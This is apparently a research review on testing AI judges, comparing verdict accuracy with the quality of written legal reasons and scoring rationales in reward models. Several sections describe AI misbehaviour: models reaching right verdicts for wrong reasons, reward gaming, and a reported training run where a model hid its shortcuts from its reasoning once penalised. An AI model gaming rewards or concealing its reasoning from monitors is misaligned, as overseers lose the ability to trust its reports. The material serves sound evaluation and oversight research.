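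Targeted testing needs far fewer cases. At five per ruling, a reference set of 200 rulings with four extra facts each needs 1,000 cases, which an AI judge could decide quickly. So the reply is partly right, since verdicts on a modest number of well-chosen cases can reveal a great deal about a judge's rule. But an operator has to know the recorded reason for each ruling to choose those cases, and is therefore no longer relying on the verdicts alone.

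Even 1,000 targeted cases cover only the facts that someone thought to write down. If the original flight was short and the record doesn't mention it, the test cases may all involve short flights too, and a judge that confines the ruling to short flights would then pass them. The judge's rationale might reveal the problem by mentioning the flight's length the first time it decides the reference ruling again, but rationales can also mislead. When Sadhu and colleagues required models to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in at least two thirds of their answers, yet their verdicts often stayed the same when the authority changed. An operator who reads "because the dog was an assistance animal" therefore still has reason to test the judge on the case about the unleashed dog.

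## Experiments with language models as judges: verdicts compared with reasoning

An operator could evaluate an AI judge by its verdicts alone if correct verdicts reliably came with good reasons. Researchers have had language models decide real and invented cases, and in some experiments they scored the written reasons as well as the verdicts.

### Thirteen freedom-of-assembly cases

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked models to act as the European Court of Human Rights in 13 cases about freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention protects. Each model received a short summary of the dispute prepared by the Court's staff. In one sample summary, Turkish police turned water cannon on demonstrators who had not notified the authorities, and one demonstrator fractured her hip. The model had to answer "violation" or "non-violation"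 and write a judgment explaining why.

The researchers tested seven set-ups: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 at low and at high reasoning effort. All of these models now have successors. Each set-up decided every case six times, with different legal material. The table shows averages across the seven set-ups.

| Material added to the case summary | Correct verdicts | Reasoning score (0 to 1) |
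|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| An outline of Article 11 doctrine, with 16 questions to consider | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the Court's guide to Article 11, found by text search | 80% | 0.68 |
| Extracts from a map linking each step of the doctrine to questions and past cases | 87% | 0.71 |
| The passages and the extracts, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| A plan for the judgment, which GPT-5 prepared from both | 96% | 0.78 |

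The last four rows use retrieval, in which software looks up material relevant to the case and adds it to the model's instructions. For the final version, GPT-5 listed the legal questions in the case, attached passages and precedents to them, and marked the ones likely to be decisive. It was told not to suggest answers. This version raised the share of correct verdicts by about 23 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10 to 35 points. Stating the doctrine alone did not significantly improve verdicts or reasons.

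Other language models graded the judgments against the Court's real ones on eight criteria. Depth of analysis and use of precedent each counted for 16% of the reasoning score, methodological rigour for 13% and legal accuracy for 10%. The other four criteria were clear sourcing, coherence, use of the facts and professional presentation. Automatic measures, such as similarity to the Court's text, made up the last 15%.

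None of the eight criteria covers whether the model decided the case on the same ground as the Court. An AI judge that based the dog ruling on "an assistance animal on a leash" could score well on this scale if it cited its precedents by paragraph and took the legal steps in the right order.

### A weak link between reasons and verdicts

Engel and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted correct verdicts. On average, a score 0.1 higher went with a chance of a correct verdict about 4 percentage points higher. They report two measures of how well this prediction works:

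- The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.604. If someone picks one judgment with a correct verdict and one with a wrong verdict at random, the first has the higher score about 60% of the time. A coin toss would manage 50%.
- The pseudo R² was 0.024. It measures how far the scores improve on a prediction that gives every judgment the same chance of being correct. Zero means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

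Even these low figures may overstate the link, because the score in this analysis also included how well a judgment used retrieved material. By the paper's formula, judgments written without retrieval should keep their reasoning score, but their reported scores are three quarters of it, as if they had earned zero for retrieval. These judgments also had fewer correct verdicts, so part of the link may only reflect which models had legal material to work with.

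Within a single treatment, the link could even reverse. These are the results when models received passages from the Court's guide:

| Set-up | Correct verdicts out of 13 | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 8 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 7 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 0.63 |

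The four set-ups with perfect verdicts had the four lowest reasoning scores. The gaps are small, so the order could easily change with other cases. But an operator who kept only the set-ups with perfect verdicts would have discarded the three whose reasoning the graders rated highest. With no legal material, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 13 verdicts right and Gemini 3 Pro got five, yet both scored about 0.61 for reasoning.

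Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes up for weak reasoning, so a model with the right passages can reach the right verdict without arguing well. The grading instructions probably also weakened the link between correct verdicts and high grades for reasoning. Because the models had seen only a summary of each case, the researchers told the graders to assess the quality of the reasoning and not to mark a judgment down for disagreeing with the Court.

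This supports scoring reasoning separately from verdicts, since a verdict score would be a poor substitute for a reasoning score. It doesn't show that the models reached correct verdicts on the wrong grounds, because nobody scored that.

The study is also smaller than its 4,914 observations suggest, because they come from only 13 cases, all about one right. With seven set-ups and six treatments, those cases make 546 combinations, and the researchers counted each one nine times through repeated grading. Repeated grading can make scores steadier but doesn't add cases. The graders also came from the same group of models that wrote the judgments, and model graders can share habits that human readers do not.

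Some models may also have memorized the rulings during training. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished training before the Court decided the 13 cases. Both still improved with the GPT-5 plan, GPT-4o from 77% to 100% and DeepSeek-R1 from 64% to 85%. But GPT-5 has later training data, and the Court's guide dates from 2025, so either could have introduced information from the judgments into the material.

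### Reasons marked by people

Model graders might be poor at recognising good reasoning, so it helps to have people mark the reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the same court. Three senior law students compared the model's reasons in 22 of the cases with the Court's. They scored how fully the model dealt with each of four steps: whether the state had interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

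The students' scores were almost unrelated to whether the verdict was correct (correlation 0.08). Judgments with correct verdicts averaged 4.27 out of 5, and those with wrong verdicts averaged 4.20. Step-by-step instructions from a legal expert raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.45, while the number of correct verdicts fell by one. This agrees with Engel and colleagues' result but supports it only weakly, because most of the students' marks were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with correctness.

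GPT-5.4's verdicts were also only about as accurate as always answering "violation" would have been. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions, and the Court had found a violation in 77% of them. Similarly, if passengers won 77% of the recorded rulings in an operator's reference set, a judge could score 77% by always finding for the passenger.

One case shows that a model's written reasons can be only loosely connected to its decision. Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. In one version of its judgment, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have been enough for a violation, so the model should have stopped there, but it continued to the remaining steps as if the point were still undecided. The Court accepted that the interference was lawful. The model missed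 the practical reason for the Court's decision, which was that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages.

Raina and colleagues also point out that they could grade only the reasons the model published. GPT-5.4 averaged between 1,700 and 3,550 tokens (word fragments) of internal reasoning per case, compared with roughly 1,000 to 1,300 in the published judgment. OpenAI does not release the internal reasoning, so a reader can't compare the published reasons with the steps that led to the verdict.

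Older models did much worse when they had to write a full judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several of them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could look up material, but its written judgment scored only 37 out of 100, the highest of any model. Across the models, 72% of the factual content was correct, but less than 40% of the legal reasoning was. The two parts of the exam set different tasks, so the results don't compare verdicts with reasoning in the same cases. The examiners worried that the models' fluent style could persuade inexperienced lawyers to accept bad arguments.

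### What a perfect verdict score leaves unknown

In some experiments that compare models with human judges, the models can look nearly flawless. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, whereas GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much as law students had.

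Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of the study, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

This is some evidence against the worry about narrowing. A judge who sympathizes with a defendant has a reason to avoid applying an unhelpful precedent, and GPT-4o did not do so. But the experiment measured only how GPT-4o decided one appeal, not how far it would still have followed the precedent once the facts began to differ.

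In a second experiment, the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim about a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time. Posner described the results in a 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors. Some of their departures from the legally correct answer may have been legitimate, because one version of the task used a flexible standard that leaves judges some discretion.

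As the welfare-benefit experiment showed, a high verdict score doesn't show which rule an AI judge applied. Consistency doesn't show this either, since a judge that always requires a leash is as consistent as one that never does.

Posner also doubts that the model's explanation shows why it reached its decision. He said in the lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

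Forecasting studies also show models reaching correct answers on a doubtful basis. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) asked four models to predict every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted individual Justices' votes fairly well, but much of that success came from the Justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. The study did not test judging or written reasons, but it does show that a model can often name the right result while missing the legal point that decided the case.

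### The missing experiment on narrowing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model reinterprets a precedent to avoid following it. Three studies address different but related questions.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests the skill a judge would need to narrow a precedent. It gives models a new case and a precedent, both described as lists of factors, and asks for every significant distinction between them. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. The models have no stake in the answer, so a high score would show that a model can find grounds for not following a precedent, but not that it would use them.

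*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concerns written rules, not precedents. It examines situations where narrow and broad readings of the same rule lead to opposite conclusions about whether someone complied. When free to choose, most models tended to favor the broad reading, though for some rules they tended to favor the narrow one. If models treat precedents similarly, they would not usually narrow one without some pressure.

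The third study, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), separates the effect of a past case's outcome from the effect of its facts. Models decided requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like under written policies, with past decisions for reference. In close calls, the recorded outcomes of similar cases made a model more likely to reach the same outcome, while the facts of those cases made it less likely to. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the recorded outcomes had an effect of tens of percentage points when the past cases were close variants of the request.

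An operator should therefore hide the recorded result from an AI judge when it decides a reference ruling again. Otherwise, the judge may match the result partly because it has just read it, which makes the match even weaker evidence about the judge's reasons.

A direct test would give a model a motive to avoid a precedent and then compare its verdict on the old case with its stated reason. Using the dog ruling, it could run as follows:

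1. The researchers give the model the founding text and the ruling's recorded reason. They tell it that recorded reasons bind it and that it has no power to change them.
2. They put two disputes on its docket: the original one and a new one about an assistance dog off the leash, with the same safety risk.
3. They give some copies of the model a reason to want the airline to win the new case, such as a reward for that verdict, and give the others none.
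4. They record both verdicts and the reason the model gives for the old ruling.

The model needs to be given both disputes from the start. If it is given only the old one, adding the leash brings no advantage, and the test would detect only habitual narrowing. Step 1 is an exception to hiding the result, because stating the recorded reason reveals who won. That is acceptable here because the experiment tests what the model does with a reason it already has.

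The likely combinations of answers are easy to interpret, with one exception.

| Verdict in the old case | Verdict in the new case | Reason given for the old ruling | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Passenger | Assistance animal | The model followed the ruling |
| Passenger | Airline | Assistance animal on a leash | It narrowed the ruling |
| Passenger | Airline | Assistance animal | It hid the narrowing, or it decided inconsistently |
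| Airline | Airline | Any | It abandoned the ruling |

To interpret the third row, the researchers could present the new case again in different words. A model that applies a leash requirement without stating it should keep finding for the airline, while a model with unstable verdicts should sometimes switch sides.

If models narrow precedents more often with the motive than without it, that would be the first direct evidence that a model reinterprets precedents to reach a preferred result. To connect this with specification gaming, the researchers would also vary the check. They would tell half the copies that only the verdict in the old case counts towards their score, and the other half that someone will compare their reasons with the record. If the first half narrows precedents more, the models are responding to the lack of a check on their reasons.

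The experiment would need many rulings, all invented so that no model could have memorized them. If, hypothetically, models narrowed 5% of rulings without a motive and 15% with one, researchers using a separate set of rulings for each group would need roughly 140 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Running the same 13 rulings many times would not make up for having too few rulings.

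The choice of motive would matter most. Lawyers' arguments are one option. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) already has models decide cases after reading opposing arguments written by another model, and one of those arguments could propose the narrower reading. But a model that accepts a lawyer's bad argument has been persuaded, which is different from having a motive to avoid the precedent. Sympathy would probably be too weak, since it did not change GPT-4o's decisions. A reward during training would be a stronger motive but more expensive to test. If models still followed the recorded reason when a narrower one earned them more reward, that would be much better evidence of their reliability than a refusal to bend the law for a sympathetic defendant.

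## What happens when training rewards verdicts, reasons or both

Researchers have compared rewards for verdicts with rewards for reasons in generative reward models, though not in AI judges. Generative reward models are language models that read two answers to the same request, explain which is better and name a winner. Developers use those choices as the reward when training other models.

A generative reward model is the closest trained analogue of an AI judge, because it writes reasons for a verdict and researchers can compare both with what people decided. But it follows no precedents, including its own earlier choices, so these experiments can show how a reward affects a model's written reasons but not whether the reward leads a model to narrow a ruling.

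### Why a reward for verdicts ignores the reasons

The usual training gives a reward model one point when it picks the answer people preferred and nothing otherwise. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, start from the average of this reward:

average reward = E[1(v = c)] = E[π(c | x)]

Here x is the comparison, v is the model's verdict and c is the verdict people gave. The term 1(v = c) is one if the two verdicts match and zero if they don't, π(c | x) is the probability that the model gives verdict c, and E is the average over all comparisons. The model also writes a reason, but the formula doesn't include it, so two models that match people's verdicts equally often earn the same reward, whatever reasons they write.

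In the dog case, "assistance animal" and "assistance animal on a leash" therefore earn the same reward, and training on the verdict does not teach a judge to prefer either.

In mathematics, a reward for correct answers still favours good reasoning to some extent, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express this as:

average reward ≈ α + ε(1 − α)

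In this formula, α is the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and ε is the chance that flawed reasoning leads to the right answer. If ε is 0.1, increasing α from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.91.

Even so, models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues used Claude to check solutions from a small mathematics model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had human annotators check models' responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems. In 17% of the responses, a flawed derivation led to the right answer.

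Narrowing is a harder case for this kind of training. A narrowed reason always gives the recorded verdict, so ε is 1 and the average reward is 1 whatever α is. Ye and colleagues did not apply their formula to precedent, but it suggests that rewarding verdicts would not discourage narrowing at all unless another ruling in the set exposed the added condition.

### Scoring reasons against a human list

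Researchers need a way to score reasons before they can reward them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from a dataset in which people had compared two answers and explained their choice. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. This produced 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each.

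The reward model then lists its own reasons, and another model matches the two lists. Each match earns between 0 and 1, depending on how fully the model's reason captures the human point. The matching is one to one, so a model can't earn credit for several human points with a single broad remark. The resulting score, which Wang and colleagues call rationale consistency, is:

rationale consistency = average over comparisons of (total match score ÷ number of human points)

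One comparison concerned short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second answer and gave four points:

- The first answer left out the product's name.
- It used hashtags, which do not suit advertisements.
- It exceeded the character limit.
- The second answer failed to mention playing in advance, as the request required.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer. The larger model found every point except the hashtags and scored 75%. The smaller one scored 0%. It praised the second answer's emojis and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

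The same gap appeared across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The difference between o3 and o3-mini matters more here than the 0.4 score, which is weak evidence about current systems because the tested models now have successors.

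Wang and colleagues call this pattern of right answers for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term AI safety researchers more often use for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The experiment doesn't show that o3-mini intended to mislead anyone. It may simply have found emojis easier to assess than character counts.

Two different models matched the reasons and produced almost identical scores (R² of 0.983, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This makes the score repeatable, but both models could still match reasons differently from a person.

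### Training on the combined score

Wang and colleagues then used the reasons in training. They multiplied two scores:

reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 or 0 and is multiplied by the score for the reasons. A wrong verdict therefore gets no reward, however good its reasons are, and a right verdict gets a reward equal to the score for its reasons. A second version of the model, trained on verdicts alone with everything else the same, serves as a comparison.

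| Training | Rationale consistency, mixed comparisons | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 25% | 24% |
| Verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Reasons × verdicts | 37% | 25% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse than before training. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons improved the reasons considerably on the kind of comparison used in training. On creative writing, which came from a separate dataset with different annotators, it mostly prevented a decline.

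Both versions earned nearly identical verdict rewards throughout training, so looking at verdicts would not have revealed the difference in their reasons. In the base model, 18% of the listed reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised that share to 62%, while training on the combined reward nearly eliminated such reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model replaced careful checking with easier cues because checking takes effort and hardly affects the verdict reward.

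This supports the idea that training only on verdicts can make reasons worse while verdicts stay good. But these models drifted towards vague reasons, such as "more detailed", whereas a narrowed reason is more specific than the recorded one, so the result does not show that such training causes narrowing. An AI judge trained only on verdicts might instead give vague reasons, which would leave the next passenger unsure what the dog ruling protects.

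Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts did not make the verdicts less accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that require knowledge and logic, the larger of two trained models scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues also used the two versions as reward models to train another model, which scored 69% on creative-writing prompts when trained with the combined version and 62% with the verdict-only version. They attribute this difference to requirements such as word limits, which a model can more easily ignore when the reward model judges by surface cues.

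Training on mathematics gave a similar result. In *PRIME*, a model was rewarded only if its final answer was right and its derivation supported that answer. It scored between 7 and 9 percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems than a model rewarded for correct answers alone.

When Wang and colleagues removed the verdict from the reward, leaving only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. An AI judge trained this way might write that a passenger's need for an assistance animal outweighs a safety risk and then rule for the airline.

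How developers combine the two scores also matters. Ye and colleagues warn that adding a score for each reasoning step to the reward can invite gaming, because the model that scores the steps makes mistakes on unfamiliar answers and training exploits those mistakes. Ye and colleagues instead use the step scores to select training examples. The model attempts each problem several times, and training keeps the correct attempts with the best-scoring steps and drops the rest. In a test on the mathematics model's answers, this removed 66% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning.

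An AI judge's operator has one advantage over Ye and colleagues, because it can compare each rationale with a recorded reason. Their step scorer had to assess each derivation without such a reference.

### Scoring reasons without a reference

Sun and colleagues object to scoring reasons by their resemblance to a human list. A model would get no credit for identifying a real flaw that people missed, and it may repeat a human point but support it with invented evidence. This objection is weaker when an AI judge's operator has decided that one particular ground binds the judge, because a different ground is then wrong even if it is persuasive.

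Their alternative, DeCert, scores a rationale on three questions, with no model explanation to compare it with:

- **Soundness:** Are the claims true, and do the conclusions follow from them? A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- **Coverage:** Does the rationale deal with the important issues? Another model lists up to six issues without seeing the rationale and weights each from 1 to 3. The score is the weighted share that the rationale addresses with sound claims.
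- **Decision support:** Do the sound claims add up to the verdict, even if everything left unsaid favours the other side?

An example illustrates the last question. For code and science questions, Sun and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes that answer A is better on the first two and doesn't discuss the others. The method counts the other two against A, so the support for A is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, or (1 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

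The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product. If any one of them is zero, the overall score is zero, so a persuasive argument can't compensate for false evidence.

In one physics question, the model compared two answers about how long light takes to travel a given distance. Answer A gave 6.62 hours, which was right, and answer B gave about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two rationales both chose A. One identified the error and scored 0.98. The other called B's figure "factually correct", preferred A mainly for its presentation, and scored 0.49. A reward for verdicts alone would have scored the two rationales equally.

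Sun and colleagues turned such differences into training data. They collected eight judgments from two models for each comparison. When some verdicts were wrong, they trained the model to prefer the best judgment to the worst, ranking any correct verdict above any incorrect one. When all the verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst if their scores differed by more than 0.25. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs, both verdicts were right and only the reasons differed.

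| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert | 67.0 | 42.6 |

RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in quality without being misled by style. The JudgeBench figures are lower than those from Wang and colleagues partly because Sun and colleagues counted a comparison as correct only if the model chose the better answer in both orders. The gains are modest but appear in both models and on both tests.

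Coverage is the weakest part of the method. The model that listed the important issues found only 29% of those that human annotators had marked in a sample of 500 comparisons. A rationale could therefore be penalized for omitting a minor issue but not for omitting a decisive one. Both trained models were small, and Sun and colleagues don't claim the gains would hold for larger ones.

### Both scores applied to the dog ruling

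Neither group tested its score on precedents. The following analysis applies their definitions to the dog ruling, and its figures are illustrations.

The recorded reason has one point, that the dog was an assistance animal. Suppose an AI judge finds for the passenger and lists its reasons, and the matching model gives full credit for the recorded point. Wang and colleagues' training score differs from their rationale consistency score because it gives more credit when matched reasons come early in the list.

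| Reasons listed, in order | Rationale consistency | Reason score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance animal | 1 | 1 |
| Assistance animal, leash | 1 | 1 |
| Leash, assistance animal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leash | 0 | 0 |

Rationale consistency is a form of recall. It measures the share of expected points that the model found, so extra points don't lower it. An extra point lowers the training score only if it comes before a matched one, so a judge that narrows the ruling can still get a full score by mentioning the leash after the matched points.

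If the judge writes "an assistance animal on a leash" as a single reason, the score depends on the matching model. That model has to check whether the reason captures the human point, but its instructions include no deduction for conditions that the human point lacks. A strict matching model might still lower the score, but an operator couldn't rely on that.

The training score can even encourage narrowing. Suppose six facts helped the passenger, the court relied on two of them, and the AI judge doesn't know which two. If it guesses two at random, its average reason score is 0.27. If it lists all six in random order, the average is 0.53, because adding a reason to the end of the list never lowers the score. But if all six reasons are read as joint conditions, the ruling applies only to cases that share all six facts.

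Penalising every extra reason would not solve the problem, because a list of reasons doesn't show whether the leash was a condition or only another point in the passenger's favour. People comparing two advertisements rarely need this distinction, since each point just adds weight to one side.

The evaluation format makes this worse. To compare models fairly, Wang and colleagues have each model list a fixed number of reasons, such as five. An AI judge that had to list five reasons couldn't report that it had decided the dog case on only one ground.

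DeCert's three questions don't detect that the ruling was narrowed to leashed animals either. The claim is true because the dog was on a leash. The conclusion follows because a passenger with a leashed assistance animal wins under the recorded ruling. The rationale also supports the verdict.

The coverage score may favour the narrower reason. Suppose the model that lists the issues gives the dog's status a weight of 3, the safety risk 2 and the leash 1. The recorded reason, which discusses the status and the risk, scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, for coverage. The narrowed reason, which adds the leash, scores 1. If the other two scores are perfect, the recorded reason gets 0.94 overall and the narrowed one gets 1. That gap is too small for Sun and colleagues to have made a training pair from it, but it favours the wrong reason.

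They designed the score to tolerate such additions. In one test, they added true but irrelevant details to rationales and counted an error if the score fell by more than 0.05. The combined score passed 79.5% of the time. This tolerance makes sense when a reader only wants to know which answer is better, because a harmless remark shouldn't count against a good argument. But in a precedent, an extra fact does harm if the judge makes it a condition.

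The soundness check could catch a judge that falsely wrote "the earlier court required a leash". But the checker would need to see the recorded reason, so the method would then need a reference.

In another test, which resembles a targeted test case, they edited one of two answers so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the model's rationale changed with it. DeCert training raised the rate of such changes from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. This test could reward the wrong behaviour if applied to the dog ruling without its recorded reason. If the edit removes the leash, a judge that has narrowed the ruling will change its rationale, while a judge that follows the ruling should reach the same verdict for the same reason.

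A score can detect narrowing only if it penalises added *necessary* conditions, meaning facts the judge requires before treating the precedent as binding. Designing that penalty is a separate task that depends on whether graders can reliably tell a condition from a description in legal prose.

### When a penalty reaches the model's private reasoning

An operator that penalises added conditions also has to decide which text the penalty applies to. Many current models write private reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before the text they publish. An AI judge might work through the dog case in that reasoning and then write a separate rationale for the parties.

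*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's private reasoning too. The figures for this run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone reading its reasoning might have wrongly concluded that it was behaving better. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, its use of these words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

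This was one small run that did not produce a released model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Still, it is direct evidence that penalising a model for mentioning its shortcuts can reduce the mentions without reducing the shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Not every such accident has had this effect. OpenAI found that the models scoring some of its training runs could read the private reasoning, but concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed in an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Google's case may have differed because its penalty applied directly to shortcuts, so the model gained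 by not discussing them. A scorer that can merely see the reasoning may exert much weaker pressure.

The operator of an AI judge has to grade the published rationale, because later parties will rely on it, but can leave the judge's private reasoning unscored and use it only to look for problems. If that reasoning includes "a leash requirement would let me find for the airline next time", the operator wants to read it, and a penalty would teach the judge to leave it out.

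Scoring verdicts and reasons separately doesn't remove the hazard. The judge can avoid a penalty on its rationale by no longer writing "on a leash" while still requiring a leash. If mentions of the leash fell by 61% after an operator introduced such a penalty, that alone would not show that the judge had narrowed fewer rulings. The operator would also need to check the judge's verdicts on unleashed dogs.

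### Whether stated reasons drove the answer

Private reasoning is useful for monitoring only if it reflects what produced the verdict. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, but that researchers worry changes in training may remove this advantage.

Ye and colleagues summarise studies published since 2023 that give further grounds for caution. In some, models' explanations left out cues that had swayed their answers, or justified a wrong answer after the fact. In others, the steps a model wrote down did not reliably influence its final answer. Later work found that models trained specifically to reason at length also often omitted what had driven their behaviour from their written reasoning.

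Written reasons still have some value as evidence despite these findings. But a model may state its real grounds in some cases and not in others, and a reader can't tell which from the text. Better scores don't remove this problem, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that a rationale reflects how the model decided. Even in their editing test, a model could have changed its explanation to fit the new facts while choosing the winner on some other basis.

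Even if a rationale misstates an AI judge's real reasons, it is still useful because the next passenger can hold the judge to what it wrote.

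## How reliably written legal reasons can be graded

The next passenger can hold an AI judge to its written reason only once there is a dispute. To catch a narrowed ruling earlier, an operator needs a grader able to distinguish "the dog was an assistance animal" from "the dog was an assistance animal on a leash" and notice that the second protects fewer people. Researchers have tested people and language models as graders of legal reasons, though mostly on broader questions than this one.

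### How far people agree

Researchers check model graders against human marks, and human marks for legal writing vary widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. A marking scheme written for the particular exam reduces this variation. In another German study, markers with a scheme had a spread of 2.94 points, compared with 5.25 for those without one.

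Model graders can meet this fairly loose standard. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, three experts marked the same answers out of ten and differed by nearly two points on average. The researchers compared each expert in turn with a panel of model graders, and the panel came closer to the average of the other two experts on 68% to 74% of the 50 answers. That is a good reason to let models mark exam answers for overall quality, but it doesn't show that they can detect one added condition.

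High agreement can also mean that there was little to disagree about. The three law students who graded GPT-5.4's human-rights judgments for Raina and colleagues agreed 97% of the time on whether a judgment included a given legal step. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.14, where 0 is the level expected from guessing. Nearly every judgment included every step, so the students could have marked every step as present without reading and still agreed. Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, corrects much less for chance when the marks are this lopsided, and by its formula the same marks would score about 0.97.

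The same problem would affect a test for narrowing. If an AI judge narrows only a few rulings, a grader that calls every reason faithful will agree with careful lawyers nearly all the time.

### Checklists drawn from the judgment

A checklist built from the court's own decision can make grading more exact. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) built such checklists from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, a collection they call LEGIT. They used a language model to turn each judgment into a tree, with the claim at the top and the issues the court had to decide below it.

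In one case, a man died with a rice cake in his mouth, and the beneficiaries of his insurance policy sued the insurer. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous, but it dismissed the claim because it did not accept that he had choked, which would have made the death an external accident. An answer earns five points for the right final order, up to two for raising the issues, and up to three for deciding them as the court did.

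Two groups of licensed lawyers used these checklists to grade answers to 44 problems, and their scores agreed at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while three small open models agreed at 0.2 or less.

The better models' main fault was leniency. The first group of lawyers marked 148 issues as missing from the answers. The second group marked 131 of these as missing, but GPT-4.1 marked only 45, and it marked 75 of the others as both raised and correctly decided. Lee and colleagues found that model graders treated similar legal concepts as the same one. This is a serious fault in a grader used to detect narrowing, because a narrowed reason is very similar to the recorded one. The overall agreement figures probably understate the problem, since half the points depend on the final order, which is easy to check.

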